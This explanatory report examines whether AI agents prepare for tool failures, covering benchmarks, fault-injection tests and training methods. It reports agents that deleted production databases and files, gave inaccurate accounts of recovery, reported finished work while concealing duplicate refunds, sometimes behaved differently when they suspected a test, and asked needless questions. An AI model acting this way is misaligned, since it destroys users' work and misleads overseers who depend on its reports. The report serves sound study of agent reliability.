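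The PocketOS case also shows that a rule can be too narrow. The agent quoted a rule against destructive "git commands" that the user hadn't requested. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, so an agent could follow that rule exactly and still delete the database. To apply the rule sensibly, the agent would have to understand that the rule is meant to prevent permanent losses.

Only the Gemini accident began with an action that failed in the ordinary sense. At PocketOS, in the home folder deletions and in the mirror, the commands worked but on the wrong target. The agent was wrong about what a name referred to, such as a volume's identifier, $HOME or a folder in the mirror. These silent failures produced no error message, so skill at handling error messages would not have helped.

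The speed of the accidents made reacting even less useful. Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds at PocketOS, and 103 seconds isn't much better. Only precautions taken beforehand, by the agent or someone else, could protect the data. At Replit, PocketOS and Baude's law school, the owners got their data back because a company had kept a copy that the agent couldn't delete. The agent is not reported to have made that copy in any of the three cases.

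### Why accidents don't give a rate

No agent in these six stories seems to have made a backup. Accidents would look like this even if agents nearly always made backups, so the stories don't show that agents generally fail to make them.

Suppose agents carry out a million risky deletions and 1,000 of them hit the wrong target. If agents make a working backup 90% of the time, they can repair 900 of these mistakes in a few minutes, and those go unreported. The other 100 become accidents. If agents make a backup only 10% of the time, 900 become accidents. Agents are far more careful in the first case, yet in both cases every accident involves an agent with no backup.

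The number of accidents would distinguish the two groups only if we also knew how many risky deletions there had been, and nobody publishes that figure. In *Claude Code Deleted 92 Images Without Asking*, Boucle counts 640 failures in Claude Code's permission system over about a year, 42 of them critical. That is one critical failure for every 24,000 uses if people used the program a million times that year, or one for every 2.4 million if they used it a hundred million times. The catalogue also reflects one person's selection of failures and judgment of which were critical.

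Some of those who collect accident reports have something to promote. Docker, which published a series of "horror stories" about coding agents, sells software for isolating programs from the rest of a computer. The list by yurukusa leads to instructions for installing the author's own tool. Their examples may all be real, but people promoting a safeguard aren't the best source on how often accidents happen. OpenAI has an interest in making accidents seem rare. It calls its deletions "extremely rare" but didn't publish a rate for them either. For its tests of destructive actions, it does report how many attempts went wrong out of a known total.

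Neutral databases also contain errors. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin recovered the data. Counting news articles can overstate the number of accidents. TechRadar published at least two articles about the 48,000 files, and InternetUA and SC Media UK based theirs on TechRadar's reporting, so at least four articles describe one Reddit post.

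One credible accident is enough to show that an agent working on a test copy can damage the live files, depending on how the copy was made. Before September 2026, a developer might reasonably have thought this was impossible.

### What a confession is worth

Several of these agents wrote apologies. Gemini CLI described its own "gross incompetence". The agent at PocketOS listed the safety rules it had broken, which Crane presented as a written confession. Replit's agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking", as Tom's Hardware reports, and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 when asked. Such messages may not be reliable accounts of what happened, though they are easy to read that way.

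An agent's explanation of an accident is better understood as new text. When a user asks an agent why it deleted the database, the harness gives the model the conversation so far, including the commands and their results, and the model writes a reply that fits. It has no separate memory of making the decision. If the user is furious and the log shows the deletion, an abject apology is a natural reply, whatever led the agent to delete the database.

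Parts of the message can still be checked. The PocketOS agent wrote that it hadn't checked whether the volume was shared between environments, and anyone with the log can verify that by looking for such a check. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, and it would explain what happened, but the log could support it only if the agent had written something similar before the deletion. A log of commands could not confirm a statement that an agent "panicked". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* rightly advised readers to treat the details that came from the chatbot with caution.

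Agents can also be wrong about facts that users need urgently. Replit's agent admitted its mistake at length but, in the same conversation, wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. Gemini CLI told Gupta that the files were in an unknown location when most of them probably no longer existed. An apology that sounds completely honest may make such errors more convincing, because people tend to believe someone who has just admitted to everything. After an accident, users are better off looking for a backup before asking the agent whether one exists.

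## How can one test whether an agent plans for failure?

Unlike accident reports, experiments can show how often agents prepare for failure. But most agent benchmarks record only whether the agent finished the task, and an agent can do damage while finishing a task, or handle every risk well and still fail.

### Successes that hide damage

A grader that checks only whether a customer received a refund will pass an agent that paid it twice. According to Trofimov and Novikov, the preprint *When to Cross the Rubicon* (2026) by Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues shows that the scorer of τ²-bench, a well-known benchmark for customer-service agents, accepts a duplicated refund. In 30 live runs, agents also reported finished work without mentioning duplicates.

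*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured a wider range of damage with SABench, a set of 201 simulated office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and defined

collateral damage = (changes the agent made) − (changes the user authorised)

with an exception for marking an email as read while handling it. In one task, a client complains by email about a technical fault and the user asks the agent to reply. Four of the eleven models sent the reply and also added a comment to an internal support ticket. The user got the reply, so an ordinary benchmark would record a success.

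Agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 SABench runs. In 11.4% of runs, they made one and also met the goal, which is about one in eight of all apparent successes. But most of these runs come from 45 ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding "Alice's email" when there are two. The agent should ask which one, so these tasks have no goal to reach and SABench automatically counts it as met. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

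An agent's success rate is also a poor guide to how much damage it does. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

SABench measures whether agents stay within their permissions, not whether they prepare for failure. Under its rules, an agent that deletes a table on request without making a backup has done nothing unauthorised, but one that makes a backup nobody asked for would have caused collateral damage. A test of foresight must therefore count reasonable precautions as authorised changes.

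Benchmarks can also fail a careful agent. In a task from *From Evidence to Action* (2026), the agent had to assess a request to backdate a refund without proof that the customer had cancelled. Claude looked for the cancellation record, read the refund conditions and didn't issue the refund. It scored zero because it labelled its decision "block" and the answer key had "defer". Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page says that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, have known faults in their grading or instructions.

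### What a fault-injection test needs

To test how agents handle a payment that times out, researchers need to cause the timeout at the same point for every agent. Otherwise, one agent may face it during a harmless search and another during a charge. Li did this in LIMBO by attaching each fault to a particular call, such as the second charge to a customer. If the agent's request was invalid, the service returned its normal error and the fault occurred on the next valid request instead.

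*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* controlled the timing less tightly. Timeouts and wrong values typically occurred at the second step, while missing tools and renamed parameters typically occurred at the fifth, because those two faults could not occur until the agent called a particular tool. Timing could explain some of the differences between the faults. The study also excluded more than a quarter of the trials with these two faults because the agent never called the tool. That is reasonable when measuring recovery, but in a test of foresight it could exclude agents that avoided a risky tool on purpose.

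Researchers also need their own record of what happened, since agents often report success after causing a duplicate. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares the whole simulated environment before and after a run, which reveals changes unrelated to the task. But this comparison misses anything the agent did and then undid, such as making a backup as a precaution before a deletion and removing the backup afterwards. LIMBO's hidden ledger captures these steps because it records each effect when it happens.

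The record needs testing too. An early version of Trofimov and Novikov's program skipped large tables, so it found no changes in any shopping cart. They found the error by running it on cases where they knew something had changed. Li ran scripted agents through LIMBO, including one that always retries, and confirmed that they succeeded and failed where they should. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) recommends that crash tests record separately whether the planned fault occurred and what the agent did, because a missing confirmation doesn't prove the fault happened.

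Researchers can build pairs of worlds that look identical to the agent but differ in whether a charge that timed out went through. An agent that always retries is right in one world and wrong in the other, so a lucky guess isn't mistaken for good judgement. The method works only if nothing reveals which world the agent is in, so Li compared agents' first actions after the timeout. These matched in 87% of the pairs and in 82% of repeated runs of the same world. If agents had been able to tell the paired worlds apart, their actions should have matched less often in the pairs than in the repeated runs.

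Runs without a fault show how much an agent's behaviour varies anyway. Without them, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* could have attributed ordinary variation in the final state to its faults. A narrower measure, such as whether there was a duplicate, can be more stable. When Li repeated 868 episodes, the two runs agreed on this measure in 96% of them.

Finally, the instructions shouldn't hint at trouble, since such hints changed what agents did in both LIMBO and ToolMaze. The tools can also give hints. A tool called "backup_table" would remind the agent to make a backup, just as LIMBO's labelled field for keys may have reminded agents to use a key.

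### How far to trust a judge

Many studies use a language model to judge what an agent did or noticed. To see how reliable the judge is, researchers compare its labels with those of a person or another model. Simple agreement can mislead, because two judges who call nearly everything harmless will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

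It is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

Trofimov and Novikov had two models judge whether agents did harm after a crash. The models agreed on 169 of 200 cases (84.5%), with a kappa of 0.63, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 58% agreement. The researchers settled the other 31 cases by consulting the databases. Only 51 of the 200 cases turned out to be harmful, so the results depended heavily on how the researchers settled those disagreements.

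Judging what an agent was thinking is harder still. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* first sorted reactions into three types: no reaction, acknowledging a problem, and noticing something odd but explaining it away. The judge and a human reached a kappa of only 0.47, mostly because they disagreed about which agents were explaining a problem away. Merging the last two types raised kappa to 0.69.

SABench compares changes with a list instead of using a model judge, but someone still has to write the list. When three volunteers reviewed 106 changes, they reached a clear majority on only 78, and agreed with SABench on 72 of those. Counting actions, such as exporting a table, would be a safer test of foresight than asking a judge whether the agent seemed to expect trouble. Researchers would have to decide before the first run which actions to count.

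### Why recovery scores miss foresight

A test that scores how an agent responds to a fault can give the same score to an agent that planned for the fault and one that didn't. For example, suppose two agents need a weather forecast. One finds a second weather service before it starts, in case the usual one is down. The other looks for a replacement only after the usual service fails. If both deliver the forecast, they get the same score.

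Most fault-injection benchmarks have this problem. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), for example, tests whether agents still succeed when the systems they depend on fail, and ToolMaze measures how often they recover. On some tests, faults hardly affect accuracy. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranks agents by how well they maintain their accuracy when conditions change. The top eight agents score between 0.97 and 1.00 for maintaining accuracy under faults, including one that completes only 44.6% of its tasks. These agents may have prepared well, recovered well or met faults that were easy to get past.

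Researchers can test for planning by removing the agent's chance to recover. *RubricRefine* (2026) allows no retries after an agent's code has run, because in some settings even a partial run does irreversible damage. This isolates what happens before the action. But the study measures how well a program improves the agent's code in advance, not whether the agent plans for problems that can stop even correct code, such as a full disk.

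LIMBO's redelivery fault comes closest to testing foresight, because only a key in the original request can prevent the duplicate. *From Evidence to Action* is also useful because it records whether the agent read certain information before a consequential step. Neither test checks whether the agent makes backups or does dry runs.

### Plans that stop partway

An agent's session may end before its plan does, so a good plan should leave things in an acceptable state wherever it stops. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines runs call by call, which seems like a way to test this. A prefix is the first part of a run, such as its first three calls. The paper calls a prefix executable if every call in it could run when the agent made it, meaning that the tool existed, the inputs had the right form and everything the call relied on was in place.

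The table shows results for GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which also supplied the tasks for *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*.

| How the agent worked | Every call could run | Task completed | Completed despite an invalid call |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no separate plan | 69% | 61% | 0 of 61 runs |
| Wrote a plan but didn't have to follow it | 78% | 78% | 0 of 44 runs |
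| Followed its plan | 47% | 94% | 88% of 106 runs |
| Followed its plan after a model had checked it | 94% | 94% | 0 of 12 runs |

Agents that followed an unchecked plan completed as many tasks as those with a checked plan, but made an invalid call in about half of their runs. The contrast was greater for Llama-4 Maverick, where 138 of its 148 successes with an unchecked plan came after an invalid call. But checking plans in advance gave no clear benefit on 164 airline and retail tasks, perhaps because customers' replies made the plans outdated.

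These measures show whether a plan works as written, but not whether it is safe to interrupt. In the migration example, one agent might copy the customer table, delete the old one and then point the website at the new one. Another might copy the table, switch the website and only then delete the old table. Both plans work if every call runs. But if the session ends after the second step, the first agent leaves the website pointing at a deleted table, while the second leaves a working website and a spare table. To test for this, researchers could stop a run after each call and check whether the website still works and the data still exist.

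### A test of foresight on one deletion

The following test is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. A user tells an agent that a migration is finished and asks it to delete the old table. The request doesn't mention backups or risk, and the harness doesn't make copies automatically. In half of the runs, the table holds customer records that would take 30 hours to rebuild. In the other half, it holds a report that can be recreated in 10 minutes with a script described in the project's notes.

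In both cases, there is a 2% chance that the deletion turns out to be a mistake. In 1.5% of runs, the migration has damaged the new table, which the agent would discover by comparing the two. In the other 0.5%, something is wrong that the comparison wouldn't reveal. Comparing or exporting a table takes one minute, and a working export can be restored instantly. The score is

score = minutes spent on precautions + (remaining chance of loss × minutes needed to rebuild)

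A lower score is better. An agent that deletes the customer table without preparing scores 0.02 × 1,800 = 36. An agent that compares the tables first, and would stop if they differed, scores 1 + 0.005 × 1,800 = 10.

| What the agent does before deleting | Customer records | Report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 0.2 | 36.2 |
| Compares the tables every time | 10 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| Exports the old table every time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
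| Exports only the customer records | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Exports every time to a folder that vanishes with the session | 37 | 1.2 | 38.2 |
| Spends 20 minutes on precautions that remove all risk, every time | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The score depends only on what the agent did before the deletion, so it is the same whether or not anything goes wrong. If only the outcome were scored, an agent that prepared nothing would look perfect in any run without a mistake. With a 2% chance of a mistake per deletion, it would get through 20 deletions unharmed about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Injecting a fault into every run would reveal the lack of preparation, but would also make every precaution look worthwhile.

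Faults are still useful for checking whether the precautions work. After each run, the researchers can restore the export and compare it with the original. In some runs, they can also damage the new table in a way that is visible only when the agent reads the names. An agent that compares the tables and sees the damage, but still deletes the old table, gets no credit for the comparison.

The same approach works for other precautions. A dry run counts if it comes before the real command and covers the same target. An idempotency key counts if the agent includes it in the original request and reuses it when retrying. The retry needs its own check because agents in *When to Cross the Rubicon* generated a new key in 29 of 66 recoveries.

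The test should penalise needless precautions, since otherwise an agent could get the best score by backing up everything. *ToolFailBench* (Soni) similarly recommends counting unnecessary tool calls. The test should also penalise an agent that refuses, without a good reason, to delete the table, since otherwise doing nothing would be the safest strategy. In SABench, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised changes, in 5.5% of runs, but on tasks with clear instructions it also stopped most often to ask a needless question, 17.3% of the time.

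How much weight to give an agent's time is partly a matter of judgement, because a minute of it may be worth less than a minute of the user's. *CASEL* (2026) uses a similar calculation to decide when an agent may act directly. It multiplies the chance of an error by the severity of its consequences and rules out direct action when the result exceeds a threshold.

Agents may also have their own thresholds for accepting risk. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) found that models differ markedly in how much risk they accept before handing a decision to someone else. The deletion test could look for a similar threshold by varying how long the table would take to rebuild. If there is a 2% chance of having to rebuild it, a one-minute export saves time on average when rebuilding takes more than 50 minutes. An agent that starts exporting at around 50 minutes is probably weighing what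 it could lose. One that exports every table, however easy it is to replace, may just have learned a habit.

An agent that suspects it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did, may prepare more for failure than it would in real use. Researchers could separately report the runs in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test, and use only the remaining runs to compare how often it made a backup.

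## Can training or prompting make agents plan for failure?

Developers can try to make an agent plan for failure by training its model further or by changing what the model reads while it works. Researchers have tried both, but mostly to improve what agents do after a tool fails. The few methods meant to make an agent prepare for failure deal mainly with its own mistakes, not with tool failures.

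### Why agents might learn to expect success

Models learn to use tools partly from recorded examples and partly from reinforcement learning. If tools nearly always work in both, training does little to teach a model to prepare for failures. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, write that most earlier tool-using systems depend on "happy-path" examples, in which conditions are ideal. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, similarly criticize reinforcement learning for simulating stable tools and clear, helpful users.

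Frequent tool failures can disrupt training, so developers have a practical reason to keep tools reliable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers made tools fail at random while a small model was learning. Occasional failures did little harm, but when 10% of calls failed, the model learned more slowly and less steadily because it completed fewer tasks and so earned fewer rewards to learn from.

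Evidence is mixed on whether agents trained with reliable tools learn to expect success. Vuddanti and colleagues tested four models before and after training on successful runs from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use examples. On tasks with injected faults, Gemma's success rate rose by 34 percentage points, but the share of faults it recovered from rose by only 9 points. Qwen's success rate rose by 23 points, while its recovery rate fell by 4. These two results fit the idea that the models learned the tasks but not how to handle faults. But Llama gained at least 27 points on both measures, and the fourth model changed little on either.

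Reinforcement learning with reliable tools can also help when tools later fail. Chen, Cai and colleagues tested models on six kinds of task with unreliable tools and confusing users. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 14.9% without extra training, 22.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 25.9% after training that included these problems. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 21.5%, 27.5% and 32.1%. For both models, ordinary training alone produced more than half of the full improvement, perhaps because the models got better at the tasks.

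Agents also encounter errors in ordinary training, where they make invalid calls and see the error messages. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning wastes this experience, because the low reward for a failed attempt doesn't show the model how it could have recovered. In LIMBO, frontier models added idempotency keys without being told to, so they have learned at least one precaution somewhere. The companies that build these models publish little about how often tools fail in training, so the explanation remains a hypothesis for them.

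### Learning recovery from examples

PALADIN teaches models to recover by showing them examples of recovery. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers take recorded runs from ToolBench and insert failures, such as a timeout or a garbled reply.
2. They cut each run off at the failure, and GPT-5 writes a continuation that includes a suitable response.
3. They fine-tune a model on more than 50,000 such runs, giving extra weight to the words that describe the recovery.
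4. When a tool fails in use, the system finds the most similar case in a list of about 55 known failures and follows the response given there.

For example, according to the list, an agent should stop and report the problem if a service denies it permission. If the server has an internal error, the agent should retry, waiting longer each time, and give up after three or four attempts.

On PaladinEval, which the researchers built by adding faults to ToolBench tasks, Gemma-3-12B without extra training had a recovery rate of 23.75%. The paper's abstract reports that recovery rose to 89.86%, but the paper's results table gives 89.68%. The table shows how Gemma did with different kinds of help.

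| Version of Gemma-3-12B | Faults recovered from |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 23.75% |
| Trained on successful runs | 32.76% |
| A second model picks responses from a prepared list | 76.34% |
| PALADIN's training without its list | 61.4% |
| PALADIN's training and list | 89.68% |

Training alone made a large difference, and so did a list of good responses. Developers who can't train a model might therefore get much of the benefit by writing such a list.

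The scores may be too high. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used for training, simulated the tools and graded the results using guidelines on how an agent should respond to each failure. A model trained to imitate GPT-5 has an advantage on this test. Real tools might also fail in ways that GPT-5 didn't simulate.

It isn't clear how well PALADIN handles unfamiliar faults. The researchers report recovery rates of 80% to 96% on errors missing from the list, but for all four models these rates match the main results to the decimal place. According to the abstract, PALADIN kept 95.2% of its recovery performance on unfamiliar tools, which would imply rates slightly below the main results.

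PALADIN teaches agents how to recover from failures but not how to prepare for them, since all its lessons start after something has gone wrong. Teaching agents to retry after a timeout could also lead to duplicate payments.

### Practising with broken tools

In reinforcement learning, a model can practise recovering from faults instead of copying someone else's recoveries. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen models on customer-service tasks for a simulated shop. In some runs retrying could work, in others the agent had to switch to another tool, and in others no tool could complete the task. Up to 40% of the remaining calls returned an error or bad data, with at most five such faults in a run.

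Random attempts rarely included enough successful recoveries to learn from, so the researchers gave the models notes during training. The notes listed which tools could replace which, rules for retrying and checking, and estimates of how often runs recovered from each kind of error. The table shows the models' success on 402 tasks they hadn't trained on, with and without the notes during the test.

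| Version | 4B model, no faults | 4B model, faults | 8B model, no faults | 8B model, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| Original model with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% | 57.2% | 39.3% |
| Trained model | 64.5% | 26.4% | 56.8% | 37.4% |
| Trained model with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 59.4% | 41.4% |

For the smaller model, the notes raised success by 16.8 points, and training raised it by 6.3. The notes helped most when the agent received an error message describing what had happened. When a tool returned a wrong fact, the notes lowered success by 4.6 points, while adding the training raised it by 10.5. Training may therefore be more useful when an agent has no error message to match against its notes.

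In the same study, standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed success under faults by less than one point when the agent had no extra tools to fall back on. These methods hardly changed success without faults either, so they seem to have taught the model very little overall. The result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training ignores failure.

The recovery skills transferred only slightly to other tasks. Without notes, the trained 4B model gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of tool use, and its change on telecom tasks was within the margin of error. These tests kept the same kinds of fault, so they don't show whether the model could handle a new kind. The researchers trained each model only once, so another run might give different results.

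Fission-GRPO also trains agents to repair errors after they happen, but it uses the model's own mistakes instead of injected faults. When an attempt fails, a second model adds an explanation of the error, and the agent practises several ways to continue. The recovery rate of Qwen3-8B rose by 5.7 points, and its overall accuracy rose from 42.75% to 46.75%.

Such training gives an agent no reason to take precautions if they never improve its reward. In Bench2Robust, a call that returns an error never takes effect, and no fault destroys anything, so a backup would only use up steps. Completing a task within 12 steps earns a reward of 1, and each further step subtracts 0.02, so a 15-step run earns 0.94. Copying a table and checking the copy would take two more steps and lower the reward to 0.90. The copy would be worth making only if it removed at least a 4% chance of losing the data and failing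 the task (0.96 × 0.94 ≈ 0.90), and in this environment that chance is zero.

The design also makes it safe to repeat any call that returns an error, including a timeout. A model that learns this from thousands of practice runs may become more likely to repeat a real payment. Training would teach caution only if some timed-out calls took effect and the agent received less reward when it caused a duplicate.

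OpenAI's training against destructive actions comes closer to teaching agents to plan for failure, but an agent can earn its reward by leaving the user's work alone. Researchers could reward preparation by setting tasks that require a risky deletion, occasionally making the deletion go wrong, and letting the agent succeed only if it can restore the data.

### Undoing completed steps

After a failure, an agent may need to undo steps that worked. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this with compensating actions, which offset earlier actions as a refund offsets a charge. RAC is a program around the agent and doesn't train the model, although the paper's subtitle is "Teaching AI Agents to Compensate" and Trofimov and Novikov describe it in similar terms.

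Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, but the car booking fails. RAC keeps a log of every call. It first retries the car booking if the error looks temporary, then asks a language model to find another tool. If neither works, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, and tells the agent what it did. It undoes actions in reverse order because later ones may depend on earlier ones.

To cancel a flight, RAC needs information on which action reverses "book flight" (here, "cancel flight") and where to find the booking reference. It checks the tool's description, then the developer's settings, and finally asks a language model. On complex problems, RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better, or more, than methods in which a language model plans the recovery, both in speed and in the amount of text the models processed.

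A developer who supplies these pairs has prepared for failure, but the agent hasn't learned to do so. If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which would be wrong for a tool that sends emails. As Trofimov and Novikov point out, compensation also requires knowing which writes took effect, which a timeout doesn't reveal.

### Learning to predict failure

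An agent that knew it was likely to fail could ask for help or take precautions. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained small models to state, at every step, their chance of eventually completing the task. The reward for each estimate was

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated chance of success and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate probability forecasts are.

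Suppose an agent succeeds at a kind of task 30% of the time. If it always states 90%, it earns 0.99 when it succeeds and 0.19 when it fails, for an average of 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.19 = 0.43. If it always states 30%, it earns 0.51 when it succeeds and 0.91 when it fails, for an average of 0.79. If it always states 0%, it averages 0.70. The agent gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success.

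Hathidara first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on recorded runs in two text games and a simulated shop. The table shows how well the model's confidence separated steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones, on the same scale as before (guessing scores 0.5). The last column gives the score of a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output.

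| Environment | Before training | After training | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The model improved in every environment, but the formula still did better in both games. Failed attempts tend to go on longer, so an agent can seem to recognize that it is failing just by becoming less confident with each step. Some of the improvement remained after Hathidara corrected for this.

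Hathidara then trained the model while it played ALFWorld, the household game described earlier. The typical gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. At the first step of a task, the trained model could already predict whether it was likely to fail. It was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

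This kind of foresight could help an agent decide when to hand a task to a person. It is less useful for choosing a precaution because it gives only one number for the whole task and the reward doesn't depend on preventing the failure. Since moves in ALFWorld always have the same effect, the model was learning about its own ability rather than about unreliable tools.

### Lessons shown only when needed

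Agents can also learn from failures without further training by keeping notes. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that such notes can do harm when an agent sees them all the time. They tested ACE, a method that builds up a file of advice from past tasks. When they removed the lessons about failures, the agent's average score in a shopping simulation rose from 0.335 to 0.391. With the lessons in view, one agent found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

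Sentry checks an agent's last five steps for problems such as loops and unsupported claims, and shows the agent lessons only when it finds one. It shows up to five lessons from similar cases, such as to broaden a search that keeps returning nothing useful. It then monitors the next ten steps and saves a new lesson only if the agent has recovered. If an action is invalid, Sentry prompts the agent to correct it.

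With a small Qwen model, Sentry raised the average score in the shopping simulation from 0.170 to 0.468 and the share of checks passed in AppWorld from 25.6% to 38.5%. To test whether its advice caused recoveries, Ji and colleagues copied 200 runs at the point where Sentry intervened and continued each one with and without the advice. The agent recovered in 60.5% of the runs with advice and 33.5% of those without it. Advice improved the final score in 74 of the 200 comparisons and lowered it in 25.

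The lessons also helped on new tasks from the same benchmarks. However, Ji and colleagues studied mistakes such as repeated actions and poor reasoning, so this result gives little evidence about whether the lessons help with unfamiliar tool faults.

Sentry's timing is suited to helping an agent repair a failure, but not prepare for one. A harness could instead show the agent a precaution just before a risky action, such as a deletion. This might avoid the distraction of constant warnings, although the Sentry experiments don't test it.

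### Advice and reflection after a fault

Even well-timed advice can make agents do worse. In *AgentFaultBench*, Sachin Gupta (2026) gave agents tasks on a private copy of GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The agents had to read some files, create a ticket, write a report and check the result. Gupta supplied the text, so the test measured whether agents could carry out the steps when tools failed.

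If an agent tried to finish before completing the required steps, it received one of two messages. The neutral message gave it another turn to keep or revise its answer. The advice message listed the unfinished steps, explained how to proceed and told the agent to report the task as incomplete if a required step was still blocked.

Compared with the neutral message, advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.33 percentage points. The measured change was 0.00 points for GPT-4.1 mini and +1.06 for GPT-4.1, but some runs with these two models didn't finish. Depending on how those runs would have turned out, the difference could be anywhere from −3.2 to +1.4 points for GPT-4.1 mini and from −4.6 to +11.1 for GPT-4.1, so neither result is conclusive.

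In 20 cases, GPT-4o mini failed with the advice but succeeded with the neutral message. In all of them, GitLab's response included an instruction to wait one or five seconds before trying again. The agent still had working tools, but after reading the advice it called none of them and reported that it couldn't finish. The instruction about blocked steps may have encouraged it to give up, though another part of the message could be the cause. In a separate study, advice also lowered the success of the newer GPT-6.1 Sol by 7.9 points, and all of the losses occurred during a burst of server errors.

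A revised message combined advice with information about which actions had taken effect. With it, GPT-4o mini produced the correct ticket and report in 82 of 96 runs, compared with 72 with a neutral message. On six related tasks that Gupta hadn't used with the revised message before, it succeeded in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 with the neutral message. The experiment didn't test the advice and the information separately, so the information may have helped more than the advice. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude didn't improve because they already completed every task where recovery was possible.

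These messages all arrived after the agent had started work, whereas ToolMaze's failure-aware prompt came before the first action and raised success. The wording, the tasks and the models differed too, so it isn't clear how much the timing mattered.

Asking an agent to reflect on its failures may not help either. ReliabilityBench, by Aayush Gupta, compared a plain agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, with one that also used Reflexion, in which an agent criticises its failed attempts and tries again. The plain agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and the reflective agent from 35 of 52 (67%). Faults lowered the plain agent's success by 7.5 points and the reflective agent's by 10. Reflection showed no benefit here, but with so few faults the difference in recovery could be due to chance, and both agents used the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

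### Thinking of a fallback first

Some methods prompt the agent to reflect before a failure. In *Devil's Advocate* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 choose an action on a website and then complete the sentence "If your answer above is not correct, instead, the next action should be:". The program saved the answers as fallbacks. If the original action didn't help, the agent went back to the earlier page and tried one of them.

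For example, one agent prepared a contingency while looking for a picture frame among several past orders. Before opening one order, it noted another to try next. The first order didn't contain the frame, so the agent went back and opened the other.

The agent completed 23.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, compared with 22.7% for a method that searched through several possible actions and 19.8% for a simpler planner. The fallbacks more clearly saved effort, since the agent revised its whole plan 0.64 times per task, 45% less often than the search method did.

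The agent prepared fallbacks only because the program made it do so before every step, whether it was about to open a menu or delete an account. The fallbacks covered choosing the wrong link, but not a broken website. The method also relies on being able to go back, and returning to the previous page doesn't cancel an order or recover a deleted file.

Later methods try to give the agent better information for foreseeing problems. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) have a model criticise the whole plan before the agent starts. To guide the criticism, they compared successful and failed attempts at the same tasks and identified three common errors: not checking an answer against every condition in the question, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources too superficially. If the agent replans later, the model criticises the new plan too.

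PreFlect scored 58.2% with GPT-4.1 and 59.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro on GAIA, a test of research and reasoning tasks, and beat the other methods in the comparison. The researchers drew the three errors from different question sets, so the lessons transfer to new tasks. The paper uses the accidental deletion of an important file to explain why foresight matters, but its tests measure whether agents find correct answers. None of the three errors concerns backups, timeouts or tools that stop working.

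*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses failed runs to write short forecasts of what an action will lead to. A forecast might warn that moving a substance will fail if it isn't in a container yet. The agent then decides how to respond. These forecasts are closer to preparation than a list of repairs is, but the instructions for writing them exclude failures caused by the environment rather than by an action. That leaves out server outages, which are among the failures an agent most needs a fallback for.

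Better prompts alone may also not be enough. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared prompting strategies and agent designs using four models and problems that took 2 to 30 actions to solve. No strategy helped reliably, and the most expensive ones cost as much as 20 to 30 times more without improving average success. When inspecting the current state before acting was optional, agents skipped it and attempted potentially dangerous or impossible actions.

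## Can the software around the agent supply the missing contingency?

Developers can build tools that make failures easy to recover from, instead of teaching a model to foresee them. In the tyre problems described earlier, a telephone for ordering a spare was enough for planners to succeed without preparing for failure. If the harness can always restore the previous state, an agent can act as if every step will work and repair whatever doesn't.

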